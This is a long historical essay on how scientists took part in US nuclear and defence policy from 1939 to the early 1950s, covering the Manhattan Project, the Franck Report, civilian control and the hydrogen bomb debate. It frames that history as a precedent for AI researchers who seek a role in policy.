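# Scientists in Nuclear and Security Policy as a Precedent for AI Researchers

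## Scientists' routes into policy and how to judge them

From 1939 to the end of the Cold War, physicists and other scientists took part in government decisions about nuclear weapons and defence, mainly in the United States but also in Britain and the Soviet Union. They wrote to presidents, sat on secret committees, ran agencies, testified before Congress and campaigned in the press. The political scientist Robert Gilpin wrote in 1962 that their entry into American political life was "one of the great events of American history". *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, opens with that quotation but is more guarded.

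*Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) sets out the questions that the physicists who built the first atomic bombs faced after the war: how far scientists are responsible for the military uses of their work, what political obligations technical experts have, and how universities, industry and the armed forces should deal with one another. These rest on a more practical question about what happens to scientists, and to policy, when the people who understand a dangerous technology try to govern it.

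People debating artificial intelligence have recently turned to the history of nuclear scientists in policy. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), an essay on a new book about Cold War science advisers, lists half a dozen similarities between the nuclear and AI debates, including scientists who keep their industry consulting secret while seeking influential roles in government. The value of the comparison depends on what the nuclear scientists achieved and whether we can distinguish real achievements from apparent ones.

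### Four routes

An inside adviser gives confidential advice to government but has no power to decide. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, was the US government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons for five years after the war, according to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), a history by a physicist who took part in some of the later events. An adviser can see secret information and speak to the person who decides before the decision is made. Officials have reason to want this, according to the chapter *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* in *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), a book on scientists in American politics, because information passes through many people on its way up a bureaucracy. Each of them can delete something, and few can add anything useful. A scientist with a secure job elsewhere can bypass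 them and give the official a candid view. The official usually has plenty of facts already, so the adviser mostly adds analysis and criticism.

An official with authority can sign orders, hire staff and spend money. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who signed a 1945 report against bombing Japanese cities, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian body that ran US nuclear weapons development, during the 1960s. Holding office also limits what a scientist can say in public. Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, told an interviewer that even someone in that post must publicly support the President's policies, whatever he thinks of them. Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* also reports his view that the job does not require misleading statements about science.

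A public critic argues openly against a policy, and may or may not have had inside access in the past. In 1957, the chemist Linus Pauling and his allies collected the signatures of 11,000 scientists against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Critics can put a subject on the agenda and bring voters and Congress into it, which advisers seldom manage. But critics are further from the decision, and officials can always answer that they have not seen the secret evidence. That answer is weaker than it seems, because the laws of physics are public. Von Hippel (1995), in *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, recalls twenty years of policy work on nuclear weapons without ever holding a clearance.

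A technical review is an expert panel's published assessment of whether a contested technology can do what is claimed. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) recounts that von Hippel began organising one on nuclear reactor safety in 1974, sponsored by the American Physical Society. People on opposing sides of a policy debate can cite the same review, since anyone with the training can check its reasoning. In *The emperor's new clothes* (1981), von Hippel argued that policy analyses need review by disinterested and technically knowledgeable peers as much as physics papers do, and asked where those peers would come from.

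A panel of experts has no special authority if its members have a stake in the answer. In the early 1960s, two committees of the National Academy of Sciences' research council reported on pesticides, and Primack and von Hippel found the reports brief, superficial and undocumented. The committee on wildlife gave two pages to the losses that pest control caused. It printed only what its members unanimously approved, and several of them had close ties to pesticide manufacturers or to the Department of Agriculture, which promoted pesticides.

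Many scientists used more than one route. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin were senior government advisers when they published their case against missile defence in 1968, and von Hippel went to work in the White House after his two decades outside government. Some activity fits none of the four routes. The dissertation *Containing science* puts scientists such as Eugene Rabinowitch in a separate group, because they pursued quiet, informal diplomacy without advising any official.

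### Security clearance

Working on weapons as an insider usually requires a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information and can be withdrawn by the government. To see a particular file, the holder must also have a "need to know", meaning that an official responsible for the subject judges that the holder's task requires it.

Francis Bator, a Harvard professor who had served in the White House, spelled out the difference in July 1971 in a letter to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. The letter survives in the file with Kissinger's reply, *Letter to Francis M. Bator from Henry A. Kissinger* (1971). Daniel Ellsberg, a former analyst at the Rand Corporation, had just given the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Bator had heard that the White House meant to cut off outsiders in response. He asked Kissinger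 to keep the list of cleared outsiders long, since the need-to-know rule already limited what they saw. A short list, he warned, would tempt an administration to use clearances politically, because refusing a new clearance is easier than cancelling an old one. (Kissinger's aide remarked drily that Bator counted himself among the right set of outsiders.)

A clearance holder has little legal protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which concerned a labourer at a submarine base, the Supreme Court held that no one has a "right" to a clearance. It reasoned that granting one is a prediction about future conduct, which can depend on something as innocent as having relatives in a hostile country, and that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not second-guess that prediction. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, cautions that officials cite the case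 to support broad presidential powers, although the court was deciding a narrow question of statute. The ruling came late in the Cold War, but the strict standard it described, that a clearance be "clearly consistent" with national security, dates from an executive order of the early 1950s.

A cleared scientist gains access to secrets but accepts limits on speech that extend beyond them. In 1950 the AEC directed its scientists not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb, as Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported. That spring it also tried to stop Scientific American from publishing an article by Bethe. According to Alfred McCoy's account in the same magazine, the AEC settled for deletions and had 3,000 printed copies burnt, though the editor maintained that the deleted statements included information already in print. Restrictions on unclassified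 information have some logic, because a cleared scientist who repeats a published guess reveals that it is right. But they give the least freedom to speak to the people best able to correct a public debate.

Ellsberg thought clearances also changed how people listened. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints his warning to Kissinger that a newcomer to secret intelligence soon regards everyone without it as a fool, and takes years to notice how often the secret material is wrong. By then, Ellsberg warned, the newcomer finds it very hard to learn from anyone uncleared. In a later interview held by the National Security Archive, he added that being trusted with secrets becomes part of a person's identity, which makes it painful to give up. This is the testimony of one man, who had broken the secrecy rule and suffered greatly for it, but it describes a plausible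 way for access to shape opinion without anyone giving an order.

### Influence, and what would have happened anyway

Influence means the difference a scientist made to a decision, compared with what would probably have happened without that scientist. The best evidence is a dated record of what the official intended before the advice, a change of course afterwards, and private papers that give the advice as the reason. Failure is much easier to establish because it requires no counterfactual. In 1967, for example, President Johnson decided to deploy missile defences although his science advisers had argued against the system.

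A decision that matches the advice is weak evidence that the advice influenced it. Officials tend to choose advisers who share their politics, as Primack and von Hippel say presidents routinely did with their science advisers, so the two would often agree even if the adviser said nothing. Officials also seek advice for political protection. Myron Tribus, a former assistant secretary of commerce, said that the National Academy's backing let him face congressional hearings with more confidence. A report used this way may matter a good deal politically even if the official had already made the decision. Evans and Matthews therefore assess function and influence separately in their study of a later White House science council.

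Even a success can be hard to credit to one scientist's advice. In June 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson published the articles that became *Silent Spring*, on the damage done by pesticides such as DDT. Garwin, then a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), handed out copies at its next meeting and urged an independent study. The study began some months later, after President Kennedy had voiced concern. It took over from an inquiry that federal officials had already started. Kennedy released the report in May 1963 and said he had told the agencies to carry out its recommendations.

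Garwin's influence here is uncertain, since the President's interest might have produced the same panel without him. Primack and von Hippel give the committee great credit for the report, but they also judge that without Carson the government would probably have kept relying on the uncritical Academy committees. On that view Carson, an outsider, provided the impetus, and the advisers made her warning harder for agencies to ignore. Even then, the panel could not stop the Department of Agriculture from spraying Norfolk, Virginia, on schedule while the panel was still deliberating. Outside groups needed another decade to end the commercial misuse of persistent pesticides.

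Memoirs and self-reports are a poor substitute for such reconstruction, since authors remember the meetings they attended and did not see the others. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped run private talks on arms control between Soviet and American scientists. Shortly before his death in 1972 he drafted a report to the Academy that credited the talks with agreements including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Von Hippel also thinks the talks helped, and they may have, but Millionshchikov was reporting to his own institution on the value of his own project. A memoir deserves more trust where it records a defeat. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, for example, recalled that he had argued against most of a planned series of nuclear tests in 1961 and that Nikita Khrushchev had scorned the idea of listening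 to him.

It is also a mistake to count rejected advice as wasted, because other people can take up the ideas years later. Von Hippel traces an intellectual debt from Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness in the 1980s back to the physicist Niels Bohr, whose proposals Churchill had blocked in 1944. The debt may be real, but so many other influences pushed in the same direction over those forty years that no one can say what Gorbachev would have done without it.

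### Co-optation

Co-optation is the process by which an institution's interests come to shape the advice or public stance of those who serve it, and it can happen without bribery or bad faith. *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, follows a well-meaning adviser who hears officials misstate the technical facts. He can correct them in public and probably lose his access, or keep quiet and hope to do more good next time. He has spent years working his way up through lesser committees, and he suspects that a yes-man would replace him. He can also see how hard the present fight is, while future ones still look winnable, so he keeps quiet to preserve his influence until nobody wants his advice. The book's case studies include only two in which advisers took their concerns to the public on their own initiative. Primack and von Hippel favoured public activism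 and chose their cases accordingly, so the count shows a pattern but not how often advisers in general speak out.

One sign that a scientist has been co-opted is a change of position after appointment that suits the employer and isn't explained by new facts. Another is a conclusion that stays the same while the reasons for it keep changing. The historian Benjamin Wilson believes he has found the second sign among the scientists who founded American arms control. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), that they defended policies they preferred on other grounds by appealing, flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, to strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would strike first. He says they always wanted more weapons research. Matias reports from Wilson's book that Bethe and Garwin had contracts with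 weapons makers at the time of their famous article against missile defence.

A contract shows that a scientist had an interest, but not that the interest influenced the argument, and these two scientists argued against deploying a weapon. Wilson called the pattern "development without deployment", which suggests he would answer that opposing deployment did the laboratories little harm as long as the research continued. If so, the strongest evidence against co-optation comes from cases in which a scientist advised against the development itself, as Oppenheimer did with the hydrogen bomb.

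An institution that selects scientists who already agree with it can look the same as one that co-opts them. Primack and von Hippel cite a 1971 study of the missile defence debate by Anne Cahn, who found that, with very few exceptions, the only presidential advisers in favour of deployment were those who also advised the Defense Department, and the only Pentagon advisers against it were those who also advised the President. This could mean that each institution shaped its advisers' opinions. But Cahn also found that supporters and opponents differed strikingly in their general political outlook, so perhaps each institution had recruited people who already agreed with it. Only a record of the advisers' views before their appointment could show which explanation is right.

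### Credibility cost

Credibility loss is the trust a scientist loses among officials, fellow scientists or the public because of a policy role. These audiences can disagree sharply. Pauling's campaign against nuclear testing led a Senate subcommittee to summon him in 1960 and ask whether Communists had helped him, and it later won him the Nobel Peace Prize. The signs of lost trust also differ by audience. Officials stop consulting the scientist or withdraw a security clearance, colleagues criticise in print or refuse to cooperate, and public distrust shows up in surveys and newspapers.

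Scientists can lose trust for reasons other than a policy role, such as being wrong or being associated with an unpopular government. John Marburger, a former head of Brookhaven National Laboratory, became President George W. Bush's science adviser in 2001 to general approval from scientists, and then, as Physics Today recounts, served an administration that adopted policies many of them deeply disliked. It is hard to tell how much of the damage to trust came from his own conduct and how much from the administration's. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, Pamuk argues that advisers cannot avoid some loss of trust. Useful advice requires judgements about goals and uncertain evidence, and each judgement compromises the neutrality on which the adviser's authority rests, but an adviser who protects that authority by refusing to make them has little to offer.

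### The institutions

Besides the AEC and PSAC, two American bodies recur in this history. JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who study defence problems for the government, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did technical analysis for Congress.

| Institution | Began | Whom it served | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | 1947 | The President, with close oversight from Congress | Congress, by law; it passed that law in 1974 |
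| PSAC | 1957, in the White House | The President | The President alone; Nixon did so in 1973 |
| JASON | 1960 | The Defense Department, later other agencies as well | The agencies that paid for its studies, by dropping the contract |
| OTA | 1972 | Congress | Congress, by cutting off its money; it did so in 1995 |

The AEC was the only one of the four that could act on its own conclusions, and abolishing it took an act of Congress. The other three could only advise, and each depended on the people it advised for its survival. PSAC was the most vulnerable, because a president who disliked its advice could dissolve it without anyone's approval.

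## Manhattan Project scientists and the first atomic decisions, 1939 to 1946

When physicists first tried to influence nuclear policy, no agency or advisory system for it existed. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction five years earlier, and he feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

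Szilard began by asking other physicists to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material that slows neutrons in a reactor. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks this probably left the German project dependent on a vulnerable supply of heavy water, though he notes that the Germans apparently overlooked accurate graphite figures published by Soviet scientists. In France, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results. According to Katja Grace's study of Szilard, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), their publication led several powers to start weapons programmes.

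### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In August 1939 Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. It warned that Germany might be working on a uranium bomb and asked for money to speed up American research. Alexander Sachs, a friend of the President, delivered it that October. According to Zachary Lerangis's article *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Palladium, 2021), a supplementary text proposed a liaison between the administration and the physicists, a post Szilard seems to have wanted for himself.

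Roosevelt instead created an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, a veteran government science administrator. The committee took months to pay out the $6,000 it granted for research. *Leo Szilard*, a profile in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nevertheless credits the letter with leading to the committee and, eventually, to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The link to the Manhattan Project is less certain. Grace concludes that the letter did alert Roosevelt, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

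Britain prompted the United States to speed up its work on the bomb. In July 1941 a committee code-named MAUD reported to the British government that a bomb was feasible. Briggs filed his copy away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and he won over Ernest Lawrence and other leading American physicists, as the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Early Atomic Science* recounts. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the government's wartime research agency, had dismissed similar pleas because they did not come through official channels. He went to Roosevelt that October, after he had officially received the British report. By Ord's figures, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the war as in the three before. The British report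 would probably have arrived even if Einstein had not signed his letter to Roosevelt.

At his meeting with Bush, Roosevelt also reserved nuclear policy for himself and a small group of senior officials, including Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant. Bush then told the atomic scientists to leave policy alone and help build the bomb. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists were doing much of the best thinking on the subject and the politicians gave it very little time.

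### Bohr's appeals and Rotblat's departure

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the project as a consultant. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, as a first step towards international control. In a 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt, quoted in Understanding Society's *The atomic bomb* (2017), he argued that no country could be sure the others were sincere until all of them had discussed what they would concede to make control work.

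Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944, and Churchill angrily rejected his proposal to approach the Soviets. Roosevelt was charming when he met Bohr in August, and told him that he agreed with the proposal and expected Churchill to come round, according to *Linkpost* (Langosco, 2022), a review of a longer study of these episodes. A month later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park and signed a secret note that rejected the proposal and called for surveillance of Bohr. Churchill wrote that Bohr "ought to be confined", as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports. Ord says that Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, but the Hyde Park note makes it more likely that Roosevelt was just being agreeable, or that he did not care enough to quarrel with Churchill.

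Einstein then suggested approaching leading scientists in other countries. Bohr refused because it would break wartime security, according to the physics magazine CERN Courier. Ord argues that Bohr's plan had little downside, since Soviet spies were already giving Moscow the secrets, but he leaves open whether it would have prevented an arms race.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, asked only to leave. He had joined to deter a German bomb. According to his 1985 account, General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the whole project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year the head of the British team told Rotblat that Germany had given up its own effort, and in December he left. Security officers accused him of planning to pass secrets to Moscow.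 He rebutted the charge but had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, which removed any influence his example might have had. The details rest mostly on his memory forty years later. His departure still shows that a scientist could quit once the original reason for the work had gone, though hardly anyone else did.

### The Interim Committee and the question of a demonstration

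Szilard planned to approach Roosevelt in the spring of 1945, but the President died on 12 April. Szilard then secured an appointment at Harry Truman's White House, which sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. At Byrnes's home in South Carolina on 28 May, Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, warned of an arms race and proposed that a group of scientists advise the cabinet. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me". Szilard came away appalled. In his account, Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

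The official discussion took place in the Interim Committee, which Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had set up in May to advise on the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists Bush, Conant, Byrnes and the physicist Karl Compton among its members. Four physicists formed its Scientific Panel: J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos; Fermi; Lawrence; and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Stimson already understood that the weapon was more than a large explosive. In his diary entry for 31 May, reprinted by Inkstick, he wrote that it "might even mean the doom of civilization". The committee nonetheless agreed the next day to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

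Arthur Compton went back to Chicago and let his scientists put their own views in writing. *Case study* (Smith, 1976) describes how reactor work there had slackened and, with Germany defeated, attention had turned to the ethics of using the bomb in combat. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, who did most of the drafting. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, argued that other countries already knew the basic science and that an American monopoly would last only a few years. It held that an arms race was certain without international control, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such control depended on. It therefore recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations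 in a desert or on a barren island.

Most experts in 1945 expected the Soviet Union to match the American bomb in four or five years, according to Michael Krepon's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. Vannevar Bush and Leslie Groves were prominent exceptions, and Groves spoke of up to twenty years. The majority forecast proved accurate when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

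Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that the Secretary was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that it left out the lives the bomb might save and the warning its use would give the world. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Rabinowitch remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

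The Interim Committee asked its Scientific Panel whether any demonstration could make Japan surrender. The panel's reply of 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), acknowledged that scientists disagreed. But the panel's four members could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used, and said they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems it raised. On 21 June the committee reaffirmed its earlier recommendation.

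The panel's answer mattered because the committee had asked for it, from men it trusted, while the matter was still under discussion. It also gave officials an expert reason to set aside the one alternative the dissenters had offered. But it may only have confirmed the conclusion the committee had reached two weeks earlier. A reply in favour of a demonstration would at least have forced a new discussion, which no petition from Chicago could do. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, suggests that heeding the Franck Report might have prevented the bombings. That may be right, but nobody with the power to act on the report is known to have read it before the decision.

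The question was also only partly technical. Whether a demonstration would work depended on the state of Japan's government, and Oppenheimer later admitted that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". All four panel members held senior posts in the project that was building the bomb, which gave them an interest in the answer. However, Ord describes them as reaching their conclusion reluctantly, and no surviving evidence shows that anyone pressured them.

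### Szilard's petition

Szilard's last attempt before the bombings was a petition to Truman, dated 17 July 1945 and signed by 70 project scientists. In his first draft, Szilard opposed any use of the bomb. In the final version, the scientists asked Truman not to use it unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities and the danger of an arms race.

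The scientists were less united than the petition suggests. At Compton's request, the laboratory's director polled 150 of the Chicago staff that month. Only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective militarily. The most popular option, with 46 per cent, was a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. Nobody had defined the phrase, which probably meant a harmless explosion to some and an attack on a real target to others. Compton could therefore present the poll as support for using the bomb.

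The petition went through official channels, which meant the Army. Szilard gave it to Compton, who forwarded it on 24 July to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. By then the order for the bombings had gone out, on 25 July, and Truman was still in Germany at the Potsdam conference. Truman almost certainly never saw the petition. (Ord writes that it went through Byrnes, probably confusing it with Szilard's visit in May.) Even prompt delivery would have left only a few days to change a plan that every senior adviser had accepted.

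Groves later looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard, and wrote to Churchill's science adviser to ask whether Szilard had disclosed secrets to the British. He found nothing. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard came out relatively unscathed but had little influence on nuclear policy. The junior signers did not have Szilard's fame to protect them, and Ord says that Groves fired many of them.

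### Civilian control

After Hiroshima the physicists were famous and could speak publicly about the bomb's existence, but the members of the Scientific Panel continued to advise the government privately. Although they had disclaimed competence in political questions in June, they wrote to Stimson in August that the country's safety could rest only on making future wars impossible. Byrnes sent word that an international agreement was not practical for the time being and that Oppenheimer should get on with his work.

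The younger scientists went to Congress over the May–Johnson bill, which War Department lawyers had drafted and the administration put forward on 3 October 1945. The bill would have given control of atomic energy to a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit, and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Representative Andrew May's committee held one day of hearings and prepared to send it to a vote. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it because they thought any law was better than delay. The panel's members had high standing in Washington, but it was already weakening their colleagues' trust in them. They had asked those colleagues to trust them and stay out of the matter, and the Chicago physicist Herbert Anderson wrote that his confidence in them was "shaken".

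Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other project sites formed associations, sent members to Washington and briefed senators and journalists. May had to reopen his hearings for a day, and Szilard testified. In November the associations formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the broader Federation of American Scientists. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time, wholly civilian commission, and Truman backed it. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act) on 1 August 1946, creating the AEC. According to Palladium, Groves was angry and speculated that Szilard had written the act.

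The fight over the May–Johnson bill is better evidence of the scientists' influence than any of the wartime episodes. The bill had the administration's support and was heading for quick passage when the scientists objected, and Congress passed a substantially different law instead. Aides in Truman's own budget and reconversion offices also disliked the bill because it made the proposed commission too independent of the President, and McMahon wanted an issue of his own. The scientists probably did most to stop the bill, but politicians with other motives contributed a good deal to its replacement.

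The scientists did not get everything they wanted from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In February of that year, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the case for military oversight and tighter secrecy. The final act gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee, made nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, and allowed the death penalty for espionage. The civilian commission went on to build far more bombs than the Manhattan Project had under General Groves.

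### International control

Many of these scientists cared more about international control, and on this issue they had a chance to influence senior officials. In January 1946 Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, his under-secretary, to prepare a policy. Acheson's committee, which included Bush, Conant and Groves, relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Oppenheimer was the board's only nuclear physicist and supplied its main idea.

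He argued that a treaty backed only by inspection would fail, because the same mines and plants could serve power stations or bombs and every government would have a motive to cheat. The Acheson–Lilienthal report (*Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946) proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium supply and run the dangerous plants itself. National and private researchers would be free to do the rest. If a country seized a plant, other countries would see it and have time to respond. The United States would have to disclose some information early and give up its bombs in stages. The report made a version of Bohr's proposal an official American document less than two years after Hyde Park. In an interview reproduced in MacTutor's *Niels Bohr and nuclear weapons*, the physicist Freeman Dyson traced the whole idea of international control to Bohr, who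 had spent long hours with Oppenheimer at Los Alamos.

Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, partly to reassure the Senate. Baruch kept the international authority but added sure punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Oppenheimer later said that he gave up hope the day Baruch was appointed, though he did not say so in public. Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946. The Soviet Union replied with a proposal to ban and destroy all existing bombs first, which would have ended the American monopoly before any controls existed. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect.

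Baruch's changes made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, but they probably did not decide the outcome. Even the original plan left the United States with the only bombs during the transition, and Stalin had ordered his own crash programme in August 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement in 1945–46. They think success would have required radically different circumstances.

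### Burja and Lerangis on institutional power

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis examine the scientists' defeats in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a report for the consultancy Bismarck Analysis. According to Langosco, they conclude that only the people with the power to make a decision can reliably shape it. In their view, good arguments, expertise, prestige and access are not enough, and people who also fail to understand how an institution makes decisions have almost no chance of influencing them.

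Lerangis's article compares Szilard with Bush to explain why some scientists had more influence on policy than others. In 1940 Bush wanted a new research agency that would report to the President. He first won over the military, Congress and Roosevelt's closest aide, and Roosevelt then approved the agency in less than ten minutes. Bush had a staff used to working in a hierarchy, and he left policy on the use of weapons largely to others. Szilard relied on petitions, had no organisation behind him, and wanted a say over everything.

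This is a persuasive account of 1945. The Army could hold Szilard's petition for a week because he relied on the Army to deliver it, and Bohr mistook Roosevelt's friendliness for a decision. But the campaign of 1946 counts against the stronger claim. None of the scientists who fought May–Johnson had a vote in Congress or a senior post in the administration. They learned how a bill moves through Congress and found a senator who wanted theirs, which fits the weaker claim that influence requires a good understanding of the institution. Langosco accepts the weaker claim but is not fully convinced by the stronger one. Burja and Lerangis could reply that one victory, won with help from inside the White House, doesn't show that influence is reliable.

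Grace's and Ord's studies add cases that do not fit the thesis well. Szilard's secrecy campaign, which Grace thinks probably slowed the German project somewhat, succeeded because physicists controlled what they published. Oliphant had no authority over any American, yet Ord counts him among the individuals who most affected the bomb's development. However, he was urging a government on the brink of war to build a weapon, which is easier than persuading one to hold back. Ord concludes that the scientists showed great foresight and had some notable successes, but did not obviously do good on balance.

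The thesis is weakest on international control, the largest of the defeats. Bush and Conant understood Washington as well as anyone, and in September 1944 they urged Stimson to plan for sharing scientific information internationally after the war. A year later Stimson, still Secretary of War, proposed approaching Moscow directly. The cabinet divided over the proposal on the day he retired, and Truman did not take it up.

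## The hydrogen bomb decision and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1949 to 1954

The Atomic Energy Act also gave the AEC a General Advisory Committee, whose members the President appointed. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included Conant, Fermi, Seaborg and the Columbia physicist I. I. Rabi.

In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The AEC asked the committee whether the United States should respond with an all-out effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb. The Super would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. The committee met on 29 and 30 October. Seaborg was in Europe, and the other eight members all advised against the effort.

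### The committee's reasons

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, within five years. Its technical objections concerned uncertainty and cost. The bomb would almost certainly need tritium, a form of hydrogen that the AEC would have to make in reactors. Only a full test could show whether a given model worked, and it might take many tests to find one that did. The committee also could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs.

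The moral argument did not depend on these doubts. A designer could always add more deuterium, so the weapon's power was limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry. The committee wrote that using it would take "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon, and attached two statements. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wrote that the United States should never produce it, whatever the Soviet Union did. They thought American restraint would set an example, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super. They also wrote that it was "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". Fermi and Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they made renunciation conditional. They wanted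 Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge, and thought instruments outside a country's borders could probably detect a test that broke it.

In the same report in which it advised against the Super, the committee asked the AEC to study a large increase in the production of bomb material and recommended more work on battlefield weapons. The AEC would have had plenty to build even if it had followed the whole report, so the committee's advice on the Super is weaker evidence against co-optation than it first appears.

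### Other channels to the President

Three of the five AEC commissioners agreed with the committee. In November, Lilienthal, who now chaired the AEC, sent Truman their views in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (1949) and wrote that he agreed in substance with the majority's reasons. The other two commissioners, Gordon Dean and the financier Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and to build the bomb if that failed.

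The bomb's scientific supporters also made their case outside the AEC. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, had been preoccupied with the Super since the war, and Lawrence ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. They and Strauss lobbied hard in private to weaken the influence of the committee's report, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had visited Berkeley and Los Alamos and come back enthusiastic. Lilienthal and his colleagues told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project", without naming them. Senator McMahon, the scientists' ally in 1946, chaired the Joint Committee and now pressed Truman to build the bomb.

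Strauss also wrote to Truman on 25 November. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949), he argued that the United States should not give up any weapon that an enemy could be expected to have, and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back for moral reasons. He quoted a statement of June 1945 in which Oppenheimer, Fermi and the rest of the wartime Scientific Panel had recommended research on the same kind of bomb. He also corrected the AEC's advice to Truman that about ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, since newer studies put the number at many hundreds.

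Two days earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had taken Strauss's side, telling the Secretary of Defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Truman referred the question to a committee made up of Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Acheson, who was by then Secretary of State (*The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

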